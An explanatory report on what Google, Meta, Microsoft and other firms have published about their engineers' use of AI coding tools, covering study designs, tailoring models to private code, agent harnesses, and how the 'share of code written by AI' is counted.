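# What large technology firms report about AI coding tools used by their own engineers

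## Internal deployment studies and how code is written at large firms

AI coding tools are programs that write, edit or explain software code using a large language model, a system trained to predict text and code. Google, Meta and Microsoft build such tools, employ thousands of engineers who can use them, and have published measurements of what happened when those engineers did. An internal deployment study is a published account, with data, of how a firm's employees used an AI coding tool in their real work or working environment.

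Much of the other evidence on AI and programming comes from people who don't work at these firms or from tasks that aren't part of a job. One much-discussed laboratory test, by Peng and colleagues, recruited its 95 participants through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that the participants worked in GitHub Classroom, a teaching environment, and that about 45% were self-employed. Such a test can isolate a tool's effect on one task, but it gives little idea of what happens when code has to fit into a company's existing systems and pass a colleague's review.

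Other researchers search public repositories, the project archives anyone can read on sites such as GitHub, for traces of AI such as a signature on a saved change, a configuration file or a branch name. This method works at enormous scale, but it counts a developer who leaves no trace as a non-user, even if she used the tool and switched the signature off. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) avoids this problem because the researchers could list every Microsoft engineer eligible to use a tool and check the logs to see who did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines Microsoft's internal usage records with the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It isn't an internal deployment study, because those developers are GitHub users at large.

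A software vendor's benchmark across its customers is also out of scope. It pools figures from many firms, which hides most of the information readers need to interpret them, including which tool each customer used, how each one reviews code, and who agreed to take part.

One of two borderline cases is a 2024 trial in which Google asked 96 of its engineers to log messages from a fake product. The task was artificial, but the engineers worked with the company's internal tools on its real infrastructure, so the trial counts under "working environment". Paradis and colleagues call it a lab study, and its results may not reflect everyday output.

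A chief executive may also give only a percentage, such as Google's figure that AI writes 75% of its new code. Such a statement describes the work of real employees, but if it comes without a method, readers can't tell whether it refers to lines, characters or whole code changes, or whether pasted code counts. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) explains how an earlier Google figure was calculated. The number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions was divided by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, excluding pasted text. Readers who dislike that rule can still work out how it affects the figure.

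### The life of a code change

Engineers at these firms submit their work as code changes, which colleagues can inspect and accept or reject before the code goes live. Google calls a code change a changelist, Meta calls it a diff, and Microsoft and GitHub call it a pull request.

An engineer who wants to fix a wrong date on an invoice starts by editing a private copy of the code, which Google calls a workspace and Microsoft a branch. When the fix seems to work, she uploads it with a short description and, at Meta, a plan for testing it. Automated tests check it first. Microsoft's guide to its own development process describes an opening round of about 60,000 tests that takes under five minutes and is enough to catch gross errors before colleagues spend time on the change.

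Another engineer then reads the code. Google requires three approvals: a colleague must judge the code correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase must consent to the change, and an engineer certified in the programming language must confirm that the code follows Google's style. One person often gives all three. Reviewers comment and the author revises, and this may repeat over several days.

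Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reports that an AI assistant helps review more than 90% of the company's pull requests, though the engineer who wrote the code still decides whether to apply its suggestions. Meta now accepts some changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each eligible diff for risk, has a language model review it, and accepts the low-risk diffs that pass every check.

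Once the change is approved, the engineer merges it into the shared codebase, which Meta calls "landing" the change and Google calls "committing" or "submitting" it. Slower, more thorough tests follow. Customers may not see the fix for some time. Microsoft's guide, for example, describes releases about every three weeks, with new features behind switches that teams turn on later. If the fix breaks something, engineers revert it, or undo it in the shared codebase. Google also has a system that automatically reverts changes that cause widespread failures in building the software. A fault that reaches a live service can make it fail, which is called a production incident.

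Firms measure each quantity they publish at one point on this path. The AI-written share, in Chandra and Tabachnyk's sense, comes from the editor, before anyone has reviewed the code. Throughput, the number of changes an engineer merges in a given time, comes from the merge, and rates of reverts and incidents come later. A tool can raise the AI-written share without changing the other measures, for instance if engineers delete much of the code they accepted or if finished changes pile up waiting for a reviewer. The amount of work in a code change also varies, so an engineer who splits the invoice fix into three small pull requests triples her count.

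### Monorepos and telemetry

Google keeps most of its code in a single repository, called a monorepo. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that in 2015 it held about two billion lines of code and was shared by more than 25,000 developers. On a typical workday, those developers committed 16,000 changes and automated systems committed another 24,000. Machine-made changes outnumbered human ones at Google years before language models could write useful code, so a firm's count of machine-made changes may include many that didn't come from AI tools.

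Meta also has a large monorepo. Microsoft's practice varies by team, and its guide gives the example of Skype, which has hundreds of small repositories. This matters to researchers because a monorepo keeps the records of nearly everyone's work in one place. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted only pull requests in Azure DevOps, one of the systems Microsoft engineers use, and so undercounted those by engineers who worked in other systems.

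The other source of data is telemetry, the records that tools log automatically. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used weekly logs from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. These logs showed how many suggestions each Microsoft engineer received and accepted, and how many prompts the engineer sent. Separate logs showed how many hours each engineer was active in a code editor, in a web browser and on the computer as a whole. Outsiders rarely have similar data. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that telemetry studies need a deployment that someone can carefully control, such as one inside a company that makes the tool.

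*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 respondents inside a technology company. Survey answers depend on respondents' memory and enthusiasm. Logs avoid that problem, but they can be incomplete. Heilman and colleagues excluded engineers with no Copilot activity, reasoning that they had probably used a different assistant. A lack of activity in one tool's logs is therefore weak evidence that an engineer worked without AI.

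### Three generations of tools

Code completion suggests the next words or lines while an engineer types. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used completion tool built on a large language model, launched in June 2022 after a preview the year before. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and in September 2023 Copilot and Cursor, a rival code editor, added chat windows with direct access to an engineer's project.

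Coding agents, which carry out a task in several steps by editing files and running commands and tests, date from early 2025. Some work while the engineer watches and corrects them. Others take an assignment, run on a remote machine and return a finished pull request; GitHub introduced one in May 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates the arrival of the three generations of tools to 2021–2023, 2023–2024 and 2025 onward, but the older tools stayed in use. When command-line agents, which take typed instructions in a text window, spread through Microsoft in January 2026, its engineers already had completion, chat and an agent inside their editors. Murphy-Hill and colleagues were therefore measuring what the command-line agents added to those existing tools.

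Results about code completion do not carry over to agents, partly because the engineers in the comparison group now use AI too. The tools also help at different stages of a code change. Demirer and colleagues model completion as helping only with writing lines of code, so code written faster must still go through testing, review and release. An agent that delivers a whole pull request does most of the writing, and an engineer then has to check work she did not do. Studies of completion cannot show whether agents save much more time or whether this checking uses up the time saved.

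Some of the measures also stop working. Acceptance rate, the share of AI suggestions shown that engineers accept, makes sense for code completion but has no obvious meaning when an agent rewrites a dozen files by itself. Even within one generation of tools, the models keep improving. Paradis and colleagues warned that an effect they found with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 might not hold for other tools or later years.

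### How the studies estimate an effect

Suppose a firm gives its 200 engineers a coding agent in March. They merged an average of 4.0 changes each per week in February and 5.0 in April. This before-and-after comparison suggests a gain of 25%, but that figure would also include the effects of any holiday in February or deadline in April.

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance. If the firm had tossed a coin for each engineer, about half would have had the agent in April and half would not. Suppose the first group merged 5.0 changes a week and the second 4.6. Both groups faced the same deadline, so the estimated effect of the agent would be 0.4 changes a week, or about 9%. The rest of the rise since February would have happened without it.

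Firms often don't assign AI tools to engineers at random, so researchers try to approximate a randomized experiment. They may use difference-in-differences, which compares the increase in merged code among users with the increase among non-users over the same months. Or they may use a synthetic control, which estimates from non-users' records how much code the users would have merged without the tool. Both methods account for changes that affect the two groups alike, but not for the possibility that engineers who chose to use the tool were about to become more productive anyway.

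A within-person comparison needs no second group, because it compares each engineer's weeks of heavier tool use with the same engineer's weeks of lighter use. If Ana, one of the 200, merges six changes in weeks when she uses the agent heavily and four in weeks when she doesn't use it, her skill, seniority and team cannot explain the gap, because they did not change. A run of easy tasks or a week without meetings could. Heilman and colleagues adjusted for the hours each engineer spent coding and browsing that week, which accounts for meetings better than for easy tasks. They judged a randomised trial unworkable because Copilot was already in wide use at Microsoft. Taking it away from some engineers would have disrupted their work and sent them to rival tools, and the result would have measured the harm of losing Copilot rather than the benefit of having it.

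Chance also affects every estimate. A different run of coin tosses would have put different people in each group and given a figure other than 0.4. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repetitions of the trial. For the invented firm, it might run from −0.1 to 0.9 changes a week. This range includes zero, so the agent may have had no effect, but it also includes 0.8, twice the estimate. With ten times as many engineers, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width, roughly 0.2 to 0.6. A larger sample doesn't correct a biased comparison, however, so data on thousands of people can give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. For their synthetic control, Murphy-Hill and colleagues report a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. If the model's assumptions hold, the true effect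 lies inside it with 95% probability.

The main internal deployment studies differ in tool, method and measure:

| Study | Firm | Period | Tool generation | Method | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and Tabachnyk | Google | Published June 2024 | Code completion | Telemetry counts | Acceptance rate; AI-written share |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google | June–July 2024 | Code completion and two related editor features | Randomised trial | Time on a set task |
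| Vukovic and colleagues | Unnamed technology company | May 2025 | Mixed | Survey | Productivity gains that staff report |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Published July 2025 | AI review assistant | Early experiments and internal data analysis | Time to complete a pull request |
| Heilman and colleagues | Microsoft | February–December 2025 | Copilot inside the code editor | Within-person comparison | Completed pull requests |
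| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft | January–April 2026 | Command-line coding agents | Synthetic control; within-person comparison | Adoption; merged pull requests |
| Adams and colleagues | Meta | Published May 2026 | Coding agents and AI review | Telemetry; before-and-after comparison; difference-in-differences | Review time; reverts; production incidents |

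## Tools adapted to a company's own code

Google and Meta built AI coding tools for their own engineers and trained the underlying models on private code, whereas GitHub Copilot is a general product that anyone can buy. A tailored tool is one that a firm has adapted to its own code, build systems or working practices. Adapting a tool is expensive, so a company choosing between a general product and a tailored one needs to know how much of the reported benefit comes from the tailoring.

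### Why public models fail on private code

A language model learns the names of functions, and the arguments they take, from the code in its training data. Public repositories often use Python's date functions but never use the functions that only Google's engineers can call. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google codebase that depends on in-house systems for storing and processing data where other companies would use open-source ones. Meta's engineers write much of their code in Hack, a programming language that Meta created and few other companies use. At Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, Java made up about 41% of the code added over three months. *CodeFuse-13B* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 90% of that Java belonged to projects built on SOFA, Ant's framework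 for financial software.

Engineers also keep adding libraries and retiring old ones, so a model trained on a company's private code last year may recommend a function that no longer exists.

Suppose the engineer who is fixing the date on an invoice needs to turn a piece of text into a date. Her company has an internal library for this, and the correct line is:

```
due = billing_dates.parse(text, region="DE")
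```

The training data of a public model contains no trace of `billing_dates`. It does contain many date libraries with a function called `parse_date` and an argument called `timezone`, so the model suggests:

```
due = billing_dates.parse_date(text, timezone="Europe/Berlin")
```

A coding tool may suggest a plausible line that calls `parse_date`, a function the company's library doesn't have, so the code fails. An engineer who knows the library loses a few seconds, but one who joined last week may go looking for the function.

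A company can train a model on its own code, which makes the model more likely to suggest the names used there. It can also leave the model unchanged and add relevant files to the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. A third option is to check each suggestion automatically and discard those that refer to missing functions. Google used such checks in an early completion tool. About 8% of the tool's suggestions in the language Go contained errors that would have stopped the code from compiling, and the checks removed 80% of these faulty suggestions, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*. In the six weeks after Google added the checks, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.3 in languages without them.

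### Training on private code at Meta

Meta released a code completion tool called CodeCompose to its engineers in the spring of 2023. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta built it from InCoder, a public model trained on 159 gigabytes of openly licensed code and 57 gigabytes of text from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The company then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on Meta's own code, using files that engineers had changed in the previous two years and leaving out deprecated code. These files contained a few billion lines, and the training took four days on 128 graphics processors.

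They also changed what the model practised. Many language models learn to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. An engineer often works in the middle of a file, though, and the code below her cursor is informative. If a later line prints `due`, the line she is writing probably creates a variable with that name. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to use both sides. InCoder had already trained on a version of this task, and Murali and colleagues adapted it to the way an editor would use the model:

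1. A program takes a file and hides a passage, starting at a character such as an opening bracket or an equals sign, where the editor would later ask for a suggestion.
2. It puts the file's path and programming language at the front.
3. If the rest is too long, it gives 70% of the available space to the code before the gap and 30% to the code after it.
4. It moves the hidden passage to the very end, with markers to show where the passage came from.
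5. Training adjusts the model to make the whole sequence more probable.

When an engineer uses the tool, the sequence ends just before the missing code, and the model generates that code. It samples from P(missing code | file details, code before, code after) one token (a small chunk of text) at a time until it reaches the end of the line.

To test the result before release, Murali and colleagues hid code in 20,000 files that the model had not trained on and counted how often it reproduced the missing passage exactly:

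| Model | Python | Hack | Flow (JavaScript) | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public InCoder | 23.1% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuned on Meta's code, InCoder's original task | 35.5% | 37.8% | 30.8% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on Meta's code, adapted task | 48.8% | 57.7% | 52.2% | 40.0% |

The fourfold improvement in Hack would be expected if the public model lacked Meta's private knowledge, and more than half of it appeared before the team changed the training task. In C++, however, private code alone moved the score by less than one point, and nearly all of the gain came with the adapted task. Some of the improvement may reflect practice with the test format, because the test hid code in much the same way as the adapted training did, with the same file details and the same 70–30 split. Murali and colleagues don't report results for a public model trained on the adapted task without any of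 Meta's code, which would have separated the effect of practice from that of private code.

Meta released the tool for Python first, then for Hack, Flow and C++, and finally for the remaining languages. At each stage it switched the tool on for another quarter of its developers until everyone had it, and the process took four weeks. About 16,000 engineers saw at least one suggestion. They accepted 22% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, and accepted suggestions made up 8% of their code by character count, excluding large pastes.

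These figures show that engineers used a tailored tool, but not what the tailoring added, because no group received the public model instead. The comments that 70 engineers posted in an internal forum are a little more informative, although people who comment publicly on a colleague's tool are hardly a neutral sample. One wrote that CodeCompose had filled in a global variable whose name the engineer couldn't remember. A public model could have done that only if the name had appeared in the surrounding code. But fine-tuning made the invoice error less likely without eliminating it. Another engineer complained that the tool suggested functions that didn't exist, where the older autocomplete had offered real ones, and a third found that its suggestions didn't match the functions' actual arguments.

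### Display, delay and context

In the summer of 2023 Meta extended CodeCompose from finishing a line to suggesting whole blocks of code. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that early users found these suggestions "jarring", because a block inserted in the middle of a file pushes down the lines the engineer is reading. The team changed the tool to offer blocks automatically only at certain points, chiefly at the end of the innermost scope (the function, loop or condition that encloses the cursor) or just after a line that opens a new one. The tool also cuts each suggestion off where that scope ends. For example, it can write the body of a function that the engineer has just named, but it suggests at most one line when the cursor is halfway through a finished function.

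Delay was a bigger problem. A typical block took two seconds to generate, and a single keystroke in that time made it useless. Engineers never saw 47% of the suggestions that the model generated. The team added a small spinning symbol to show that a block was being generated, made the servers faster and cancelled requests that were no longer needed. The median wait for a block fell from 2,000 to 750 milliseconds, and the faster servers increased the number of characters that engineers accepted by 16%.

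Blocks ended up as 16% of the suggestions displayed and 42% of the characters accepted. Dunay and colleagues also tracked keystrokes saved, which they define as accepted characters divided by typed characters. This figure rose from 9% to 13% with the new interface and the faster servers. It reached 17% when Meta replaced InCoder with CodeLlama-7B, a newer public model that Meta had developed and that the team again fine-tuned on internal code. Neither step measures the value of private training, since the tool had private training throughout. (The two papers disagree about the original model. Murali and colleagues give it 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and Dunay and colleagues give it 6.7 billion.)

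Google's engineers also gained a lot from changes outside the model. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion tool trained on a keystroke-by-keystroke record of how Google's engineers edit code. Engineers often typed faster than the model could respond, so the team let the tool reuse its earlier suggestions. If it has suggested `Build()` after the letter B and the engineer types u, it offers the remaining letters without running the model again. With this cache, the acceptance rate for suggestions rose by 17% and the share of code written by AI rose by 41%, both relative to their earlier levels.

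They then added the engineer's recent edits to the prompt, along with passages from other open files that resembled the code around the cursor. This shows the model names from the company's private code without training it on that code. In a two-week randomised trial with more than 2,500 engineers in each group, the change raised the acceptance rate by 5% and the share of code written by AI by 11%, even though the longer prompts increased the median delay by 46%.

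A large firm also has records of its engineers at work, which no public repository contains. Google began training models on these records with a method called DIDACT. According to Google Research's *Large sequence models for software development activities*, each training example pairs the state of a file and an intention, such as a reviewer's comment, with the action the engineer took in response.

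Smart Paste, a feature in Google's editor that suggests edits to pasted code, depends on such records. Pasted code often needs new variable names or imports, and in Google's logs, engineers edited 72% of pastes afterwards. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (*Smart Paste*, 2025) fine-tuned a small Gemini model that had already been trained on Google's code, using more than seven million logged pastes. They included pastes that needed no repair because early versions that were trained only on repairs interrupted people too often. The suggestions arrive after a median of 346 milliseconds. Engineers accept 45% of them, and the accepted suggestions account for just over 1% of the company's code.

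Nguyen and colleagues say that existing models gave mixed results in early tests, but they publish no figures. At first, a suggestion disappeared as soon as the engineer moved the cursor. When the researchers kept it on screen for at least two seconds, acceptance rose by 30.4%. Acceptance also rose gradually while the model stayed the same, as engineers learned to accept nearly correct suggestions and fix them. Anyone who compares this year's model with last year's by acceptance rate will therefore mistake some of that learning for an improvement in the model.

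Google's third feature, Transform Code, lets an engineer select some code and type a short instruction such as "add tests". Its model had trained on Google's internal code, which was mostly finished and reviewed, so it tended to delete lines that engineers were still working on. Tabachnyk and colleagues asked volunteers to record the edit they had wanted whenever they rejected a suggestion, then fine-tuned the model on about 400 of these corrections. In a randomised trial, acceptance rose from 55% to 63%. This is good evidence that a small amount of private data can help, but the gain came from better handling of unfinished work, since both versions of the model had already trained on Google's code.

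Tabachnyk and colleagues compared 36,000 engineers who adopted Transform Code during 2024 with 18,000 who did not, and estimated that adoption increased the number of changes an engineer submitted each month by 17.5% (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the estimate. But in early 2025 the median user turned to the feature only 24 times in four weeks, according to *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025). About one small edit per working day seems too little to produce such an effect. A likelier contributor, which Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge, is that engineers who move from planning to coding have more reason to try an editing tool and also submit more changes.

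### From the model's weights to the harness

Fine-tuning stores private knowledge in a model's weights, or parameters. With a coding agent, a firm can supply that knowledge while the model works. An agent that has never encountered `billing_dates` can search the repository for it, read the file and call `parse` correctly. If it still gets the call wrong, it can run the code, see the error and try again. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, context and permissions, determines what the agent can search, run and change. A firm can adapt the harness without training the model.

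Zup, a Brazilian software company, built an internal coding agent called CodeGen. Pinto, Camargo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* that CodeGen sends a language model the engineer's request, some facts about the project and a list of available tools. When the model calls a tool, a program on the engineer's machine runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model answers in plain text.

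Most of the team's effort went into the tools. Models tend to drop passages when they rewrite a long file, so the editing tool accepts only an old piece of text and its replacement. In the prompt, the team instructs the model to read a file before changing it, to guard against edits to code that doesn't exist. The team also found that forbidding the agent to delete files with one tool was pointless while it could still delete them from the command line. New users usually approve each edit and command themselves, then switch to the autonomous mode once they trust the agent.

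Pinto and colleagues conclude that an agent's usefulness depends on the engineering around the model rather than the model itself. They may be right, but they don't report error rates from before and after these changes or compare one model with another. Much of what they describe would also help at any company, such as an editing tool that replaces text instead of rewriting files. Access to Zup's internal systems is specific to Zup, but they don't measure its effect separately.

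Large firms still adapt model weights. Meta has fine-tuned a model to help with code review, and Google has gone much further with Gemini for Google, a version of its general Gemini model. Kini and colleagues trained it on roughly a trillion tokens of internal material, including code, review comments, documentation, performance logs, and failed builds with the edits that fixed them.

Google first continued training a fully pretrained Gemini on internal data, but the model's score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%, and its score on a test of turning plain English into code fell from 74.6% to 36.3%. Starting from an earlier stage of Gemini's training and mixing in some of the original data recovered most of the loss, bringing the scores back to 12.0% and 70.3%. A firm that adapts a model's weights risks making it worse at other tasks, and has to repeat the work for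 each new base model. Kini and colleagues evaluated a version based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google had released Gemini 3 by the time they published.

### The argument that tailoring produces the gains

The case for crediting tailoring with the reported gains needs four premises:

1. Much of the work at a large firm depends on private libraries, languages and build rules.
2. General models make more mistakes in this work than tailored tools do.
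3. Engineers finish more work when the tool makes fewer such mistakes.
4. A general tool would not have produced most of the gain anyway.

The first premise is clearly true of Google, Meta and Ant Group, but it would be much less true of a young company that writes Python with open-source libraries.

The evidence that training a model on a company's own code improves it is mixed, and may be getting weaker. In 2023, Meta's fine-tuning of InCoder quadrupled the share of exact matches in Hack. Kini and colleagues report that Gemini for Google scored only 5% higher than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of typical Google engineering tasks, and 4% higher on a test of code edits. The two firms used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a strong general model given the relevant files should gain less from training on private code than InCoder did.

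The third premise has had little direct testing, because most of these accounts measure acceptance rates, characters or keystrokes. A firm can raise these numbers a good deal by changing how quickly a suggestion appears or how long it stays on screen, as happened with multi-line suggestions and Smart Paste.

The fourth premise is the one I would expect a sceptic to attack, and several well-known results give it no support at all.

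Di and colleagues trained Ant Group's CodeFuse model mostly on public code, with some internal code in the fine-tuning, and collected feedback from staff who used it. They did not compare it with other models in daily work because deploying a competitor would have taken too much time and effort. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) later compared 335 Ant programmers who had CodeFuse with 884 who did not, and estimated that it increased the lines of code they produced by 55%. The gain was statistically significant only for programmers with a year of experience or less. The study was not randomised, because Ant had given the tool to two whole departments. Even a randomised trial would not have shown how a general model would have performed, because the comparison group had no AI tool. The same limitation applies to Google's 2024 trial, in which Paradis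 and colleagues gave one group completion, Smart Paste and natural-language editing together.

Companies that use general products report gains too. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave GitHub Copilot to randomly chosen developers. The published version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, reports a 26% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The command-line agents that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied at Microsoft also included Claude Code, which is made by an outside company, Anthropic. Companies can therefore benefit from coding tools that aren't adapted to their own code. Adapting the tools might increase the benefit, but comparing firms can't show whether it does, because Google and Accenture differ in far more than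 their coding tools.

A firm can isolate the effect of tailored weights only by giving two randomly chosen groups of its engineers the same harness, one running a general model and the other a tailored version of that model. Kini and colleagues did this in September 2025 with 29,000 Google developers, who weren't told which model they had. The group with Gemini for Google, the tailored model, needed 23% fewer iterations to get what they wanted from the agent. They accepted 4.5% more of its blocks of code, and the share of accepted code that survived into the submitted change was 17% higher. Developers with the general model had more trouble with internal build rules and imports, the kind of mistake to expect from a model that isn't tailored to the company's code.

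This trial is the best evidence that private training helps, but it has weaknesses. It covered only seven working days. Some developers in the control group noticed that their tool had become worse and looked for ways to get the tailored model back. They were evidently used to it, so the results partly reflect their annoyance at losing a familiar tool. The number of submitted changes that used the agent rose by 11–14%, but Kini and colleagues don't report whether developers submitted more changes overall. Developers may have given the agent work that they would otherwise have done by hand.

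Kini and colleagues also left out a comparison with retrieval, in which software finds relevant internal files and adds them to a general model's prompt. This omission matters because a good harness may provide much of the benefit of private training. A trial with four groups could test this. As an invented example, suppose engineers with a general model and a plain harness merge 5.0 changes a week. Private training alone raises this to 5.5, a tailored harness alone raises it to 5.6, and the two together raise it to 5.7. Private training would then add 0.5 changes a week at a firm with a plain harness, but only 0.1 at a firm that had already adapted its harness. None of the firms has published real figures, and outsiders can't easily produce them because firms seldom let anyone else test models on their private code.

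## How much of the code AI writes

In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Other firms give similar figures. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts Snap, the company behind Snapchat, at 65%. Such a percentage depends heavily on what the firm counts, so it may not match the share of engineers' work that AI now does. Even an accurate count of AI-generated lines wouldn't show whether engineers finish more work.

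### Acceptance rate, AI-written share and code volume

Google's acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that engineers accept, counting only suggestions that stay on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer isn't typing. Chandra and Tabachnyk put it at 37% in June 2024. The AI-written share is the part of new code that a firm credits to AI. Code volume per engineer is the number of lines an engineer merges in a given time, whether a person or AI wrote them.

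A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a high AI-written share. Google's engineers accepted 37% of suggestions and had an AI-written share of 50%, while Meta's accepted 22% of CodeCompose's suggestions and got 8% of their code from them. Google's acceptance rate was less than twice Meta's, but its AI-written share was about six times as high. Longer or more frequent suggestions can produce such a gap.

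The AI-written share is also a poor measure of how much code engineers produce. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week and AI now accounts for 75% of her code. If she writes 250 lines herself and AI writes 750, her total hasn't changed. If she still writes 1,000 lines and AI adds 3,000, it has quadrupled.

The counting rule matters just as much. Imagine that the engineer from the invoice example merges five code changes in a week. She writes four of them in her editor, typing 6,000 characters and accepting another 4,000 from code completion. These four changes come to 400 lines, 160 of them from the completion tool. For the fifth change she asks a coding agent to write tests, and she merges the resulting 600 lines as they stand. Her firm could report any of these shares for the week:

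| What the firm counts | Credited to AI | Total | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed or accepted in the editor | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Merged lines | 760 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Code changes with any AI help | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Counting accepted characters leaves out the agent's code, because the agent never offered her a suggestion to accept. Counting lines gives the tests more weight than the other four changes combined, though the tests may have been the easiest part of her week. Counting code changes gives a change with one accepted variable name the same credit as a change the agent wrote entirely. If the agent had written the same tests in 1,200 lines, she would have accomplished nothing more, but AI's share of merged lines would have been 85% and her code volume would have been 60% higher.

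### Google's percentages

The share of new code that Google says is written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that human developers review the generated code, but neither it nor Semafor explains how the share is calculated. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, told investors that engineers were "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces", but gave no percentage.

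Under the rule that Google's own engineers published, the AI-written share of the company's code was already 50% in June 2024. Four months later, the company announced 25%. The share surely didn't halve in that time, so this series almost certainly uses a different rule.

One possible difference is pasted code, which Chandra and Tabachnyk left out. If engineers type 5,000 characters, accept 5,000 from AI and paste 10,000, counting the pastes lowers AI's share from 50% to 25%. Google may also have measured the code after review, when engineers had already deleted some of what they accepted. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the rule stayed the same from 2024 to 2026.

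Google's reported share of AI-written code rose from 25% to 75% in eighteen months. Some of that increase is probably real, because coding agents became common during that period, but it is much harder to tell how much. A rule designed for code completion doesn't cover an agent's edits, so Google must have decided at some point how to count them. That decision could account for part of the increase.

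### Anthropic's share and its code volume

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

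Claims about how much code AI writes had already caused confusion when they didn't specify which code was counted. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines on average. The share was probably closer to 90% counting all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone ran once.

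Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

AI's share of Anthropic's code may be well above the reported 80%. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. Engineers who spend their days directing agents are unlikely to be typing more code than before. More likely, they didn't type all of the remainder. Anthropic says in a footnote that its attribution has gaps and that the remainder includes auto-generated code.

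### From lines of code to research progress

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has estimated how much more research people produce when their code output rises eightfold. Kwa treats research as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. The simplest version uses what economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function:

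research output = C^a × N^(1−a)

Here C is code output, N is the output of all other work, and a is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets a at 0.5. If N stays the same and C rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. So the eightfold figure would overstate the gain in research output almost threefold, even if every new line were as valuable as an old one.

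This version makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa relaxes it with a more general function, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution sets how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Researchers in the model also shift their hours to whatever adds most. Kwa's equations then give these results for an eightfold rise in code:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time then spent coding | Gain in research output |
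|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The estimate hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because either way it has to fit the eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much, which leaves them many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they code for most of the week, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the rise. The model does rule out the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. People who had spent half their time on each could then at most double both, so they would have no use for eight times the code.

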